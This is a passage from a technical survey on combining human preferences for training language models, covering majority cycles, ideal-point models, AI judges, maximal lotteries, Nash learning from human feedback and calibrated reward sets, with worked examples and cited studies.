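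This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity, and it applies to any such model, whether or not the noise is logistic. The Majority population violates it. A beats B 60% of the time and B always beats C, so A should always beat C, but A wins only 60% of the time. The test can therefore reject a single-score model even when the majorities don't form a cycle. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A beat C at least half the time. Of the two populations, only the Cyclic one fails this weaker test.

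A violation in pooled win rates isn't evidence against ideal points, since the Majority population fits on a line. To test a distance model this way, a developer would have to ask each rater the same questions repeatedly and estimate each rater's win rates separately.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, measure the average shortfall in $P(A \succ C)$ over all sets of three options. This average counts shortfalls but not surpluses, so sampling error alone makes it positive. They therefore simulate noisy choices from a single ordering, without assuming a particular formula for the noise, and check whether the real shortfall is larger than the simulated ones.

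### Counting cycles

Cycles are the most striking violations, but sampling error can hide a real cycle or make one appear where none exists. Suppose a developer collects 100 comparisons of each pair in the Cyclic population. If raters were evenly split, the standard error of a win rate would be $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 100} = 0.05$, or five percentage points.

| Majority | Win rate | Standard errors from a tie |
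|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65% | 3 |
| B over C | 75% | 5 |
| C over A | 60% | 2 |

A cycle requires all three majorities, so the evidence for it is only as strong as the evidence for the narrowest one. If raters were evenly split between C and A, 100 comparisons would produce a result at least as lopsided as 60 to 40 about 6% of the time. With 400 comparisons per pair, a 60% majority would be four standard errors from a tie.

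False cycles are more of a danger when a developer searches many sets of three. If raters are evenly split on all three pairs and the comparisons are independent, the three majorities point in random directions. Two of the eight possible combinations are cycles, so a quarter of such sets will appear to be cyclic however many comparisons the developer collects. Individual raters can also seem to cycle when they don't. A rater who has a consistent ranking but chooses correctly with probability $p$ on every pair will produce a cycle with probability

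$$p^2(1-p) + p(1-p)^2 = p(1-p)$$

A rater who makes a mistake in one comparison out of ten would appear to have cyclic preferences in 9% of sets of three outputs. A raw cycle rate is hard to interpret until the developer compares it with the rate that mistakes and near-ties would produce.

### How many dimensions can represent any rankings

The last test is to fit maps with more and more dimensions and see how well each predicts choices held out from the fitting. If accuracy levels off near the ceiling set by raters' consistency, the number of dimensions at that point is enough. If it levels off far below the ceiling, the model is missing something that extra dimensions can't supply, such as how the other options shown affect a rater's choice.

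Accuracy on the comparisons used for fitting can't settle the question, because a map with enough dimensions can fit any set of consistent rankings. Bogomolnaia and Laslier (2004) proved in *Euclidean preferences* that the rankings of $N$ raters over $m$ responses always fit a map with

$$d = \min(N,\, m-1)$$

dimensions. There are two constructions behind this formula. One uses $m-1$ dimensions and puts the responses at equal distances from each other, at the corners of a triangle for three responses or a tetrahedron for four. A rater at the centre is equally far from all of them, and a small step from the centre can produce any ranking. The other gives each rater an axis, places every response along it by how much that rater likes it, and puts the rater very far out on the same axis. From there, only the response's position on that axis makes much difference to the distance. Thorburn, Polukarov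 and Ventre (2022), in *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model*, make the same observation about any distant ideal point, which ranks responses as a weighted sum of their features would.

An ideal-point model needs at most three dimensions to fit any set of rankings of four responses, however many raters there are. A model with hundreds of dimensions can therefore fit any rankings that raters could give for a typical prompt, so a perfect fit is no evidence that raters choose by distance from an ideal point. The model still can't represent a rater with cyclic preferences. It is also more restrictive when the responses can't be placed freely, as in PAL, which computes their positions from existing embeddings.

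Changing how the model measures distance doesn't make the test stricter. Zeitlin and Coupette (2026) prove in *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms* that the same number of dimensions is enough for a family of distances, including Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences along each axis. They also point out that Bogomolnaia and Laslier's proof that some rankings need this many dimensions relies on raters who are indifferent between responses. Thorburn and colleagues report that rankings without ties may need one fewer dimension in some cases.

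### What a low-dimensional map rules out

A distance model is much more restrictive when it has few dimensions. The table shows how many different rankings one map can accommodate. *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences* (Dvořák, Pokorný and colleagues, 2026) attributes the formula used here to Bennett and Hays.

| Responses | Possible rankings | On a line | On a plane | In three dimensions |
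|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 7 | 18 | 24 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 46 | 916 | 10,366 |

The Cyclic population is the smallest example of a pattern that low-dimensional maps can't fit. Its three rankings, A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, don't fit on a line. Each moves the first response of the previous ranking to the end. The four rankings made this way from four responses don't fit on a plane, and in general the $k$ rankings of $k$ responses don't fit in $k-2$ dimensions.

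Rankings from a small panel may fit a two-dimensional map whatever the raters prefer. *2-Dimensional Euclidean Preferences* (2022) shows that a plane can represent any rankings of three responses, and any rankings of up to seven responses by three raters. A test of the map therefore needs at least four responses, or at least eight if there are only three raters.

Thorburn and colleagues calculated how poorly a low-dimensional map must fit preferences if every ranking is equally likely. When the number of dimensions is small compared with the numbers of raters and responses, almost no population fits exactly. They then considered fitting the best possible map to a population, drawing a new rater at random and placing that rater at the best available point. In some cases, the map must still put at least 7% of response pairs in the wrong order on average, and the actual error could be much larger.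 The calculation assumes that the population already has at least as many different rankings as the map can represent.

Real raters don't choose rankings at random, though. Nearly everyone ranks a fluent answer above gibberish, and people who like one blunt answer tend to like other blunt answers. Thorburn and colleagues say it isn't clear how a more realistic distribution would change their results. If most differences in taste come from a few sources, a low-dimensional map could do much better than the theory suggests.

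Dvořák and colleagues tested whether 7,743 sets of complete rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, fit exactly on a plane. They found that 7,300 don't, 383 do, and 60 are still undecided. But over half the sets come from a single collection of sports seasons, so those sets aren't evidence about people's tastes. One unusual ranking can also make a whole set fail an exact test, even if a two-dimensional map gets nearly every comparison right.

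The evidence from elections is more relevant because it concerns people's choices. In *Euclidean revealed preferences*, Henry and Mourifié tested whether Americans vote for the candidate nearest to them in ideological space, and strongly rejected this model in three national elections. But voters may also care about a candidate's competence or character, which is the first departure in the table above.

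Checking for an exact fit can also be computationally hard. Fast methods were known for one dimension, but *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences* (2016) proves that for any fixed number of dimensions above one, the problem is as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution. Dvořák and colleagues nevertheless settled 98.7% of the PrefLib sets in under a second each, mostly by finding a simple pattern in the preferences that rules out a fit. The bigger obstacle with AI feedback is that raters' answers are incomplete and noisy, so testing how well the model predicts choices withheld from fitting is usually more informative than checking for an exact fit.

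### Embeddings that reflect preferences

*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) applies this kind of test to opinions that people expressed in their own words. It uses 11 datasets from online deliberations, with 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements. Five are Polis conversations on subjects such as Brexit and Seattle's minimum wage. Three come from Remesh, another platform where people vote on each other's statements, and three are surveys, two on abortion and one on chatbot personalization.

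Each test item is a triplet consisting of a text written by a participant, a statement they rated higher and a statement they rated lower. A method gets the triplet right if it scores the higher-rated statement as the better match for the participant's text. Random guessing would get half of the triplets right.

The researchers first measured closeness in ordinary text embeddings. The best of the four they examined, sentence-T5-XL, got 65.2% of triplets right, and the others got 58% to 60%. That could mean the embeddings capture people's opinions, or only that people who agree tend to use similar words.

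To separate the two explanations, they had GPT-4o rewrite participants' texts into 875 harder triplets. In each, one new version kept the opinion but changed the wording, and the other kept the wording but reversed the opinion. For example, a text saying that something "should be legal" because religion has no place in politics became one saying that it "should be illegal" because religion has a place there. Sentence-T5-XL chose the version with the same opinion only 48.3% of the time, and two of the other embeddings did so less than 10% of the time. Most of the embeddings' apparent ability to capture people's preferences therefore came from wording.

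Fine-tuning on similar artificial triplets raised sentence-T5-XL's accuracy to 80.0% on the hard triplets, but only to 68.6% on the natural ones. In the survey on chatbot personalization, fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 65.9%.

Participants' votes helped more. For each dataset, the researchers learned a linear projection $L$ that reduces the original embedding $\psi$ to 20 dimensions, and used it to predict how much a participant who wrote text $a$ would like statement $x$:

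$$U(a,x) = -\|L^\top\psi(a) - L^\top\psi(x)\|^2$$

This is an ideal-point model that places people on the map based on their own words. The researchers compared it with three alternatives fitted to the same votes, each of which drops one of the model's assumptions.

| Method of scoring | Natural triplets | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Inner product | 77.9% | 73.3% |
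| Distance, with different projections for participants and statements | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| Distance, with a nonlinear transformation | 73.5% | 66.5% |

On natural triplets, the accuracy of distance and inner product differed by only 0.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs, so people's actual votes gave no reason to prefer either. Distance was 7.8 points more accurate on the hard triplets, but participants never voted on those. GPT-4o wrote both statements in each triplet, and the researchers decided in advance which was correct. The result shows that distance was less easily misled by wording, which matters if a model will be used on texts unlike its training data, but it doesn't show that people choose by distance.

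The distance and inner-product methods differ only by the term $\|L^\top\psi(x)\|^2$, apart from a constant and a factor of two. This term is the same for every participant, and Blair and colleagues suggest that it may measure the quality of a statement. If so, distance may have done better partly because it captures something everyone wants more of, which raters could value even if they had no ideal points. Adding a separate quality score to the inner product would help test this explanation, but none of the four methods does so.

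Distance is the same in both directions, but endorsement doesn't have to be. Someone who writes "AI should never lie" would probably endorse "AI should never lie to children", but someone who writes the statement about children might not endorse the broader one. The second alternative can represent this asymmetry because it uses different projections for participants and statements, but it didn't improve accuracy on natural triplets.

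Accuracy rose as the researchers added dimensions and levelled off at about 20. That is many more than the two dimensions of a Polis map or the one in Community Notes, though it may partly reflect how many directions in the embedding are needed to recover an opinion from text. The researchers' map can't fit every possible set of rankings, because one linear projection determines where every text goes. It is unclear how much of the remaining 22% error is random, since that depends on how consistently people would repeat their votes.

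The study leaves open whether preferences about AI outputs fit the assumed model. Its statements are mostly political opinions, and even those in the chatbot survey are opinions about chatbots, not chatbot answers. Two answers to a medical question may take the same position but differ in accuracy, length and warmth. Raters might want as much accuracy as possible but have an ideal length, so a model that combines distance from each rater's ideal with a quality all raters value could fit better than one that uses either alone.

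Blair and colleagues also caution that their tests of how well the model ranks statements for one person don't establish that distances are comparable between people. They advise against using such embeddings for binding decisions. A developer who averages the distances over raters to choose a response would be relying on this comparability, which the main tests didn't cover.

### How common cycles are in theory

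Majority cycles matter more to a developer than most other violations, because no ranking can agree with every majority when there is a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that some reward model can match every majority preference exactly when those preferences contain no cycle. Matching every majority preference is a weaker requirement than matching the win rates. The Majority population has no cycle, so such a reward model exists for it, but the standard loss still ranks B first.

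They also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, if at least three raters draw their rankings independently from a family of random distributions. In the simplest case, where every ranking is equally likely, three raters ranking three responses produce a cycle one time in 18. Thirty responses contain ten separate sets of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is more than 43%. With 300 responses, it is more than 99%. The chance that some response beats all the others also falls toward zero as responses are added.

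These results apply to raters who have little in common. If opinions lie along a line, Black's theorem rules out majority cycles however many responses there are. Even when there is a cycle among 300 responses, it may involve only poor ones that the policy would never give. Cycles are therefore possible and sometimes likely in theory, but we need data to learn how common they are among real raters.

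### Cycles in AI judges

Most of the measurements concern AI judges, which are language models that compare responses in place of people. A cycle in a judge's preferences means that a single system is inconsistent, but majorities can cycle even when every rater is consistent, as they do in the Cyclic population. The rates at which AI judges cycle are therefore relevant to developers who train on AI feedback, but they can't be used to estimate how often human majorities cycle.

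*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measures the share of instructions on which a judge's preferences form a cycle, with model A's answer preferred to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a rate of 2% for one set of labels that GPT-4o gave to chatbot responses. Its weaker judge, Llama-3.1-8B, was more prone to cycles than GPT-4o. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before each comparison made cycles more common, even though it improved accuracy. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarizes earlier research and also describes cycles as common and more frequent in weaker judges, with rates that vary between tasks.

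Some of these cycles probably come from near-ties. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (*Pairwise or Pointwise?*, 2025) gave four AI judges pairs of responses that followed their instructions equally well. The judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, but when they scored the responses separately, they gave identical scores 85% to 93% of the time. A judge that has to find a difference between equal responses may base its choice on something irrelevant. When the researchers rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, the judges reversed their preference about 35% of the time in direct comparisons and 9% of the time with separate scores.

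Cycles between near-equal responses may do little harm to an overall ranking. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had AI judges compare school texts and student essays that people had already rated. Gemma-3-4B produced far more cycles than GPT-5.4-nano, but the ranking fitted to its choices didn't agree significantly less with the human ranking. A low cycle rate is therefore not a reliable way to tell which judge is better.

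Chawla and colleagues found stronger evidence that mistakes and near-ties don't explain everything. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of 50 items in four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. They varied the wording and the order of the options. Even with the wording and order fixed, every model violated stochastic transitivity on every task by more than noise around a single ranking of the items would produce. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

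One proposed explanation for the violations is that each model mixes several consistent orderings, as a population of raters does, and that these may reflect conflicting values in its training data. A mixture often predicted hidden choices better than a single ordering did. But conflicting values can't explain disagreement about half-lives, where the mixture for Qwen 2.5 14B had the equivalent of 4.5 orderings. And in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the method selected a single ordering, so a mixture doesn't explain the violations there.

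### Cycles among human raters

There is much less evidence about people. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), 20 graduate-level students judged answers to a sample of 50 questions. Their judgments were inconsistent and not fully transitive, especially on the harder questions. Random mistakes would produce the same pattern, since people make more of them when answers are close in quality. The result therefore doesn't show that anyone has stable cyclic preferences.

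Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixture to human choices about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, and found the equivalent of about 2.6 orderings. The choices came from many people, so the orderings may belong to different groups, as in the invented populations. But several orderings don't have to produce a cycle; the Majority population has two, and its majorities are consistent.

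None of these studies measures how often human majorities form cycles over AI responses. That would take many more judgments of each pair than developers usually collect. Confirming one cycle whose narrowest majority is 60% would take about 1,200 comparisons, 400 for each of three pairs, but many responses in preference datasets appear in only one comparison. Developers therefore can't assume that cycles are rare, and may want an aggregation rule that gives a sensible answer when one occurs.

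## Combining majority preferences without a score or a map

When majority preferences form a cycle, whichever response the developer picks, most raters prefer some other one. But a policy assigns a probability to every response, so the developer doesn't have to pick just one. Using only win rates, the developer can find a mix of responses that no single response beats.

### Maximal lotteries

The maximal lottery is a strategy for a game in which two players each choose a response without seeing the other's choice, and a randomly drawn rater picks the one they prefer. In the Cyclic population, a player who always chooses B loses 65% of the time to an opponent who notices and chooses A. Always choosing A or C has the same weakness. A player using the maximal lottery instead chooses at random, with probabilities that win at least half the time on average, whatever the opponent does. If both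 players use it, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

If $M(y,y')$ is the majority margin of $y$ over $y'$, a mix $p$ is a maximal lottery when

$$\sum_y p(y)\,M(y,y') \ge 0 \quad \text{for every response } y'$$

Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Germain Kreweras and Peter Fishburn, who published on it in 1965 and 1984.

The lottery gives all the weight to a Condorcet winner if there is one, so in the Majority population it always picks A. In the Cyclic population, A beats B by 30 points, B beats C by 50, and C beats A by 20. When three responses form a cycle, each one's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 50%, B 20% and C 30%. The table shows each weight multiplied by that response's margin against a possible opponent.

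| Opponent | From A (50%) | From B (20%) | From C (30%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | −6 | +6 | 0 |
| Always B | +15 | 0 | −15 | 0 |
| Always C | −10 | +10 | 0 | 0 |

Every response ties with the mix, and so does any combination of responses. B, which had the highest fitted score, has the smallest weight in the mix. For larger sets of responses, a linear program finds the lottery.

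The lottery also doesn't depend on how often each response appears among the comparison candidates. With a reward model, the winner in the Majority population changes from A to B once C makes up more than 20% of the candidates. The lottery gives A whatever C's share, even if C is missing. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 proof by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only rule meeting versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to rules that return a mix. According to Halpern and colleagues, maximal lotteries also have the best possible worst-case guarantee on average utility when raters are anonymous and follow the Bradley–Terry model.

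### Nash learning from human feedback

A linear program needs a list of responses, and a language model can write far too many to list. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, instead trains the policy toward the equilibrium. The developer first fits a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the share of raters who would choose the first. In the next step, called self-play, the preference model compares the policy's own responses with each other, and training makes the winning responses more likely.

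As in RLHF, developers add a KL penalty, and here it applies to both players:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi') - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

$P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a rater prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. This game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{P(y \succ \pi^*)/\lambda}$$

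The formula is the same as for RLHF, except that a response's win rate against the policy itself replaces its reward. That win rate changes whenever the policy changes.

Suppose the base policy in the Cyclic population gives each response a third of the time. The responses' average win rates against it are their Borda scores, so the first round of self-play favours B, just as a reward model would. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) shows that the first round generally matches RLHF where each response's reward is its average advantage over the base policy. Once B is common, A wins more often because it beats B, and once A is common, C wins more often for the same reason. The policy could keep circling like this, so existing algorithms either average the policies from all the rounds or add a second penalty for moving too far in one round.

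The table shows the equilibrium for several KL penalties when the base policy gives all three responses equally often.

| KL penalty | Majority population (A / B / C) | Cyclic population (A / B / C) |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 1$ | 36% / 37% / 27% | 34% / 34% / 32% |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 64% / 31% / 5% | 44% / 32% / 24% |
| $\lambda = 0.01$ | 100% / 0% / 0% | 51% / 21% / 28% |
| None | 100% / 0% / 0% | 50% / 20% / 30% |

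The same $\lambda$ keeps the policy closer to the base than it does in RLHF, because win rates can differ by at most 1, while rewards can differ by more. A heavy penalty also weakens the majority's influence. At $\lambda = 1$, B is still slightly more common than A in the Majority population.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared self-play with standard RLHF by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour. Each dataset had 2,048 simulated comparisons. In one test, 60% of raters ranked blue first, then red, then green, and 40% ranked red first, then green, then blue. This is the Majority population with blue as A, red as B and green as C. The RLHF model almost always answered red, while the self-play model almost always answered blue. Without green as an option, the RLHF model's answer changed to blue, and the self-play model's answer stayed blue. When three equal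 groups of raters had preferences that formed a cycle, the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time, but the RLHF model settled on green, which was no more popular than the others.

The experiment confirms that self-play can find the right mix of three one-word answers. It doesn't test whether self-play can do the same with long answers, where the policy has to discover good responses before it can compare them. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies this exploration as a key obstacle and proposes a training method that encourages it.

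### Preference models that can represent cycles

Nash learning can only respond to a cycle if its preference model can represent one. A reward model can't, because it predicts each choice from the difference between two scores. A general preference model replaces that difference with a function $U$ of both responses:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(U(y,y')\big)$$

If $U(y,y') = r(y) - r(y')$, this is the Bradley–Terry model again, and the values of $U$ around any loop of three responses sum to zero. In the Cyclic population, the log odds around the cycle are 0.62, 1.10 and 0.41, which sum to 2.12. Any single set of scores must therefore get the log odds of at least one pair wrong by 0.71 or more. Koriyama and Liang use the largest such sum to measure how far preferences are from fitting one score.

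A network that reads both responses together can learn any pattern, but it has to run once for every pair. It may also favour whichever response comes first. A cheaper design gives each response two numbers, $a_y$ and $b_y$, and predicts each pair from

$$a_y\,b_{y'} - b_y\,a_{y'}$$

Swapping the two responses always reverses the sign, so their order can't affect which one is preferred. If A is (1, 0), B is (−1, 0.3) and C is (−1, −0.2), the formula gives exactly the majority margins of the Cyclic population: 0.3 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A. Larger sets of responses may need more than two numbers per response.

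The preference model must also account for raters who have no preference. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that forced choices still lead to the maximal lottery if indifferent raters pick at random. Developers can help ensure this by showing the two responses in random order, since some raters may favour whichever comes first.

### Results on ordinary language tasks

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that in early text-summarising experiments by Munos and colleagues, a model trained with Nash learning won 59.8% of comparisons with an RLHF version of the same model. Rosset and colleagues followed in 2024 with Direct Nash Optimization, which has a theoretical version that converges to the equilibrium and a simpler practical version.

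Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, rebuilt the practical version and tested it on two models in 2024. For each prompt, the model being trained wrote five responses, and GPT-4o added one of its own and scored all six from 0 to 6. The DPO loss used pairs whose scores differed by enough, and the process ran for three rounds. The table shows win rates against GPT-4o with a statistical correction for length. GPT-4o was also the judge.

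| Model | Before training | After three rounds | Ordinary DPO | Average length before and after, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 45.3% | 37.0% | 2,237 → 3,786 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 18.4% | 7.1% | 1,375 → 7,506 |

These gains don't show that the method handles disagreement better, because one AI model scored all the candidates for a prompt on a single scale, and such scores can't form a cycle. Fresh training data and GPT-4o's own answers could explain much of the improvement. In separate runs on Llama, leaving out GPT-4o's answers lowered the results by 6 to 10 percentage points. Tsai and colleagues also trained each configuration only once and warn that using GPT-4o as both teacher and judge may inflate the results.

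Researchers have since reported further gains. Nan and colleagues found consistent improvements over the RLHF and Nash methods they tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) adapts Nash learning to image generators. But better benchmark scores can come from better optimisation as well as better aggregation. Testing the aggregation directly would require prompts on which human majorities are known to form a cycle.

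### Moving from one response to a better one

Koriyama and Liang propose an alternative in which the policy revises its own responses. Starting from a response $x$, it draws the next response $y$ with probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{U(y,x)}$$

so responses that raters prefer to $x$ become more likely. Repeating this step is a Markov chain, a random process in which each move depends only on the current state. Whatever response it starts from, the chain settles into the same long-run mix.

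In this example, the base policy gives the three responses equally often in the Cyclic population. A revision of B then produces A 58% of the time, B again 31% and C 10%. The chain's long-run mix is 37% A, 35% B and 28% C. RLHF with $\lambda = 1$ gives 35%, 38% and 27%, which puts B first instead of A. If a single score explains all the preferences, the chain, Nash learning and RLHF lead to the same policy. Koriyama and Liang prove that the chain and Nash learning also nearly agree when the cyclic part of the preferences is small.

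A chatbot could use the chain when a user asks for another answer. Suppose three equal groups form a cycle, and the chatbot always moves to the response that most raters prefer to the current one. Each move then gives every rater a response one place higher in their ranking, until they reach their favourite. If the first response is random, it takes two responses on average to reach a user's favourite, compared with three if the chatbot draws each one independently. This depends on the example's symmetry. Koriyama and Liang extend the result to more general preferences under certain conditions, but their simulation has only 20 abstract responses and no language model.

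### Several reward functions that vote

The methods above produce one policy from the win rates. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead train several reward functions, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of outputs, the total weight of the functions that score one output higher equals that output's win rate over the other. The error is the average squared difference between that weight and the win rate.

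In the Cyclic population, three reward functions with the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B and weights of 40%, 35% and 25% match the win rates exactly. The developer could train one policy on each function and use these weights to draw a policy at random for each user. If each policy gives the response its function ranks first, users get A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%. This differs from the maximal lottery because it reflects how many raters put each response first, rather than how the responses do against each other. Always giving A would beat this random draw by 5.5 points.

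Pairwise win rates don't always determine these shares. If every win rate is 50%, people could be evenly split between A > B > C and C > B > A, or between B > C > A and A > C > B. B would never be given under the first split, where nobody ranks it first, but would be given half the time under the second. Asking people to pick the best of three or rank all three would determine the shares.

A small set of reward functions can still come close to the win rates. If each function copied the preferences of one randomly drawn rater, $k$ functions would have an expected squared error of at most $1/(4k)$, or at most 0.01 for 25 functions. But developers can't copy raters' preferences directly, and the researchers prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set unless P = NP. They therefore add reward models one at a time, training each on the error that the earlier ones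 leave and then adjusting all the weights. This method requires several raters per pair, because the target is the share who chose each response, but it doesn't require rater IDs.

They trained sets of up to eight Llama-3-8B-based reward models on four datasets. On all four, two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single reward model on new prompts, and the gains tapered off at about six. But they treated the single model as predicting 0% or 100% on every pair, which makes it easy to beat when raters disagree. On a pair that splits 60 to 40, the single model's squared error is at least 0.16, while always predicting 50% gives an error of 0.01. Always predicting 50% beats that single model on any dataset where the average majority is below 75%.

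| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Average majority |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | People | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | Scores from AI models | 76% |
| Reddit summaries | People | 84% |

The results on PersonalLLM and the Reddit summaries are therefore more convincing than the other two. A comparison with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model's predicted probabilities would be a stricter test.

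### The Habermas Machine and the Schulze method

Sometimes a group needs one statement rather than a mix. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in Science in 2024, drafts statements that a group can endorse. Each person first writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model writes many candidate group statements, and a second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the winner. People then criticize it, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

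The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares responses using chains in which a majority prefers each response to the next. A chain's strength is the size of its narrowest majority. One response ranks above another if the strongest chain from the first to the second is stronger than any chain from the second to the first. The method works as follows in the Cyclic population.

| Pair | Strongest chain from the first | Strongest chain back | Higher |
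|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A over B: 65% | B over C over A: 60% | A |
| B and C | B over C: 75% | C over A over B: 60% | B |
| A and C | A over B over C: 65% | C over A: 60% | A |

The result is A > B > C, which goes against the narrowest majority, the 60% who prefer C to A. If there is a Condorcet winner, it always comes first, so the method also picks A in the Majority population.

The study had 5,734 participants. In a direct comparison, people preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time. Participants' views also tended to move closer together during the discussions, and the researchers found similar results with a representative sample of the UK population. The human mediators were other participants, so the study doesn't show how the machine compares with professional mediators. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the voting rule, because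 the language model's writing may have mattered more.

Like Freedman's juries, the Habermas Machine uses predicted votes, so an error about one person's views can change the outcome in a small group. But its participants can read the winning statement and object to it, whereas raters whose labels go into a reward model usually don't see the result.

### Random answers and outvoted minorities

A maximal lottery can give two people different answers to the same question. That may be welcome when they ask for a story but troubling when they ask about abortion, because the chatbot would seem to change its position at random. Supporters can reply that language models already vary their answers, and that any fixed answer would go against a majority when majority preferences form a cycle. This reply is weaker for someone who asks only once and so sees one answer rather than the mix. For highly contested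 questions, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer, although too many refusals make a model less useful. Another option is to show several answers together.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the lottery mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner, and then it always includes at least three. So even if only 51% of raters want the answer "yes" and 49% want "no", the lottery always gives "yes". In the Majority population, it always gives A, which 40% of raters rank last. Liu and colleagues argue that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences because Condorcet winners become rare as the number of responses grows, but their proof assumes that raters rank responses at random and independently.

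Even when the lottery mixes responses, it doesn't represent each group in proportion to its size. In the Cyclic population, 35% of raters rank B first and 25% rank C first, but the lottery picks B 20% of the time and C 30% of the time. It would never pick a response that 10% of raters rank first and everyone else ranks last.

Drawing from a calibrated set of reward functions protects minorities better. In the Majority population, it gives B 40% of the time. But it can also give an extreme or harmful view its share of the outputs. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues therefore measure how often each reward function disagrees with a randomly drawn rater, and prove that removing the extreme outliers adds only limited error. This filter doesn't separate harmful views from merely unusual ones, so the developer still has to decide which views to leave out.

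### Near-copies

Adding an exact copy of a response only splits the original's share of the lottery between the two. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that adding a near-copy can have a large effect, however close it is to the original. Suppose 51% of raters prefer A to B, so the lottery always gives A. The developer then adds A′, a new version of A that 98% of raters like very slightly more. The other 2% rank A > B > A′, so A′ loses to B by 49% to 51%. Now A beats B by 2 points, B beats A′ by 2, and A′ beats A by 96. The lottery now gives B 96% of the time, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

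This can happen only when the original vote is close. In the Majority population, at least 10% of raters would have to rank another response between A and its near-copy A′ before that response could get any weight. A KL penalty also reduces the effect. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a base policy that gives B half the time, adding A′ raises B's share from 48% to 59%. That is still a large change from adding a reworded answer. The weighted reward-model loss of Procaccia and colleagues has a guarantee against near-copies that the lottery lacks.

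### The cost of training

Self-play needs new responses and new judgments in every round, whereas ordinary DPO can reuse a fixed dataset. Tsai and colleagues' three rounds covered about 64,000 prompts with five responses each, so another model had to score roughly 320,000 generated responses. The scorer doesn't have to be GPT-4o. With larger open-weight models as scorers, the runs kept 62% of the improvement against GPT-4o for Llama and 82% for Mistral. To save computing resources, Tsai and colleagues trained only small add-on modules, on four GPUs.

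Nash learning has a further difficulty if the developer wants the final policy itself to converge. Koriyama and Liang explain that this typically means drawing responses from a blend of the current and base policies, which is hard to do exactly. Their Markov chain avoids the blend, but it needs a model that can revise any given response. Calibrated reward functions require another round of fine-tuning for each function, and usually a separate policy to train and store.

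When the cyclic part of the preferences is small, a developer may need only a few rounds. Koriyama and Liang prove that in this case the first round roughly reproduces RLHF and the second makes most of the correction for cycles. The guarantee doesn't cover preferences with a large cyclic part, which are the ones a single score fits worst.

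## How much raters lose when the preference model is wrong

RLHF, Nash learning and the other methods can pick different responses from the same comparisons, so some of them must sometimes pick a response that is worse for raters on average. Social choice theorists measure this loss with a ratio called distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, in the worst case over all the utilities raters might have. A method with a distortion of 1 always finds the best response, and one with a distortion of 2 may deliver only half the best achievable average utility. This standard is demanding because finding the best response can require knowing everyone's utilities, and the method has only comparisons or rankings.

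### Losses when raters only give rankings

Suppose three equal groups of raters rank four responses. One group ranks A first, another C and the third D, but all three rank B second. B beats each of the others by two to one, so it wins under the Borda count and under every rule that picks a Condorcet winner. But if raters value only their first choice, B is worth nothing to anyone while A is worth something to a third of them, so the distortion of these rules is infinite.

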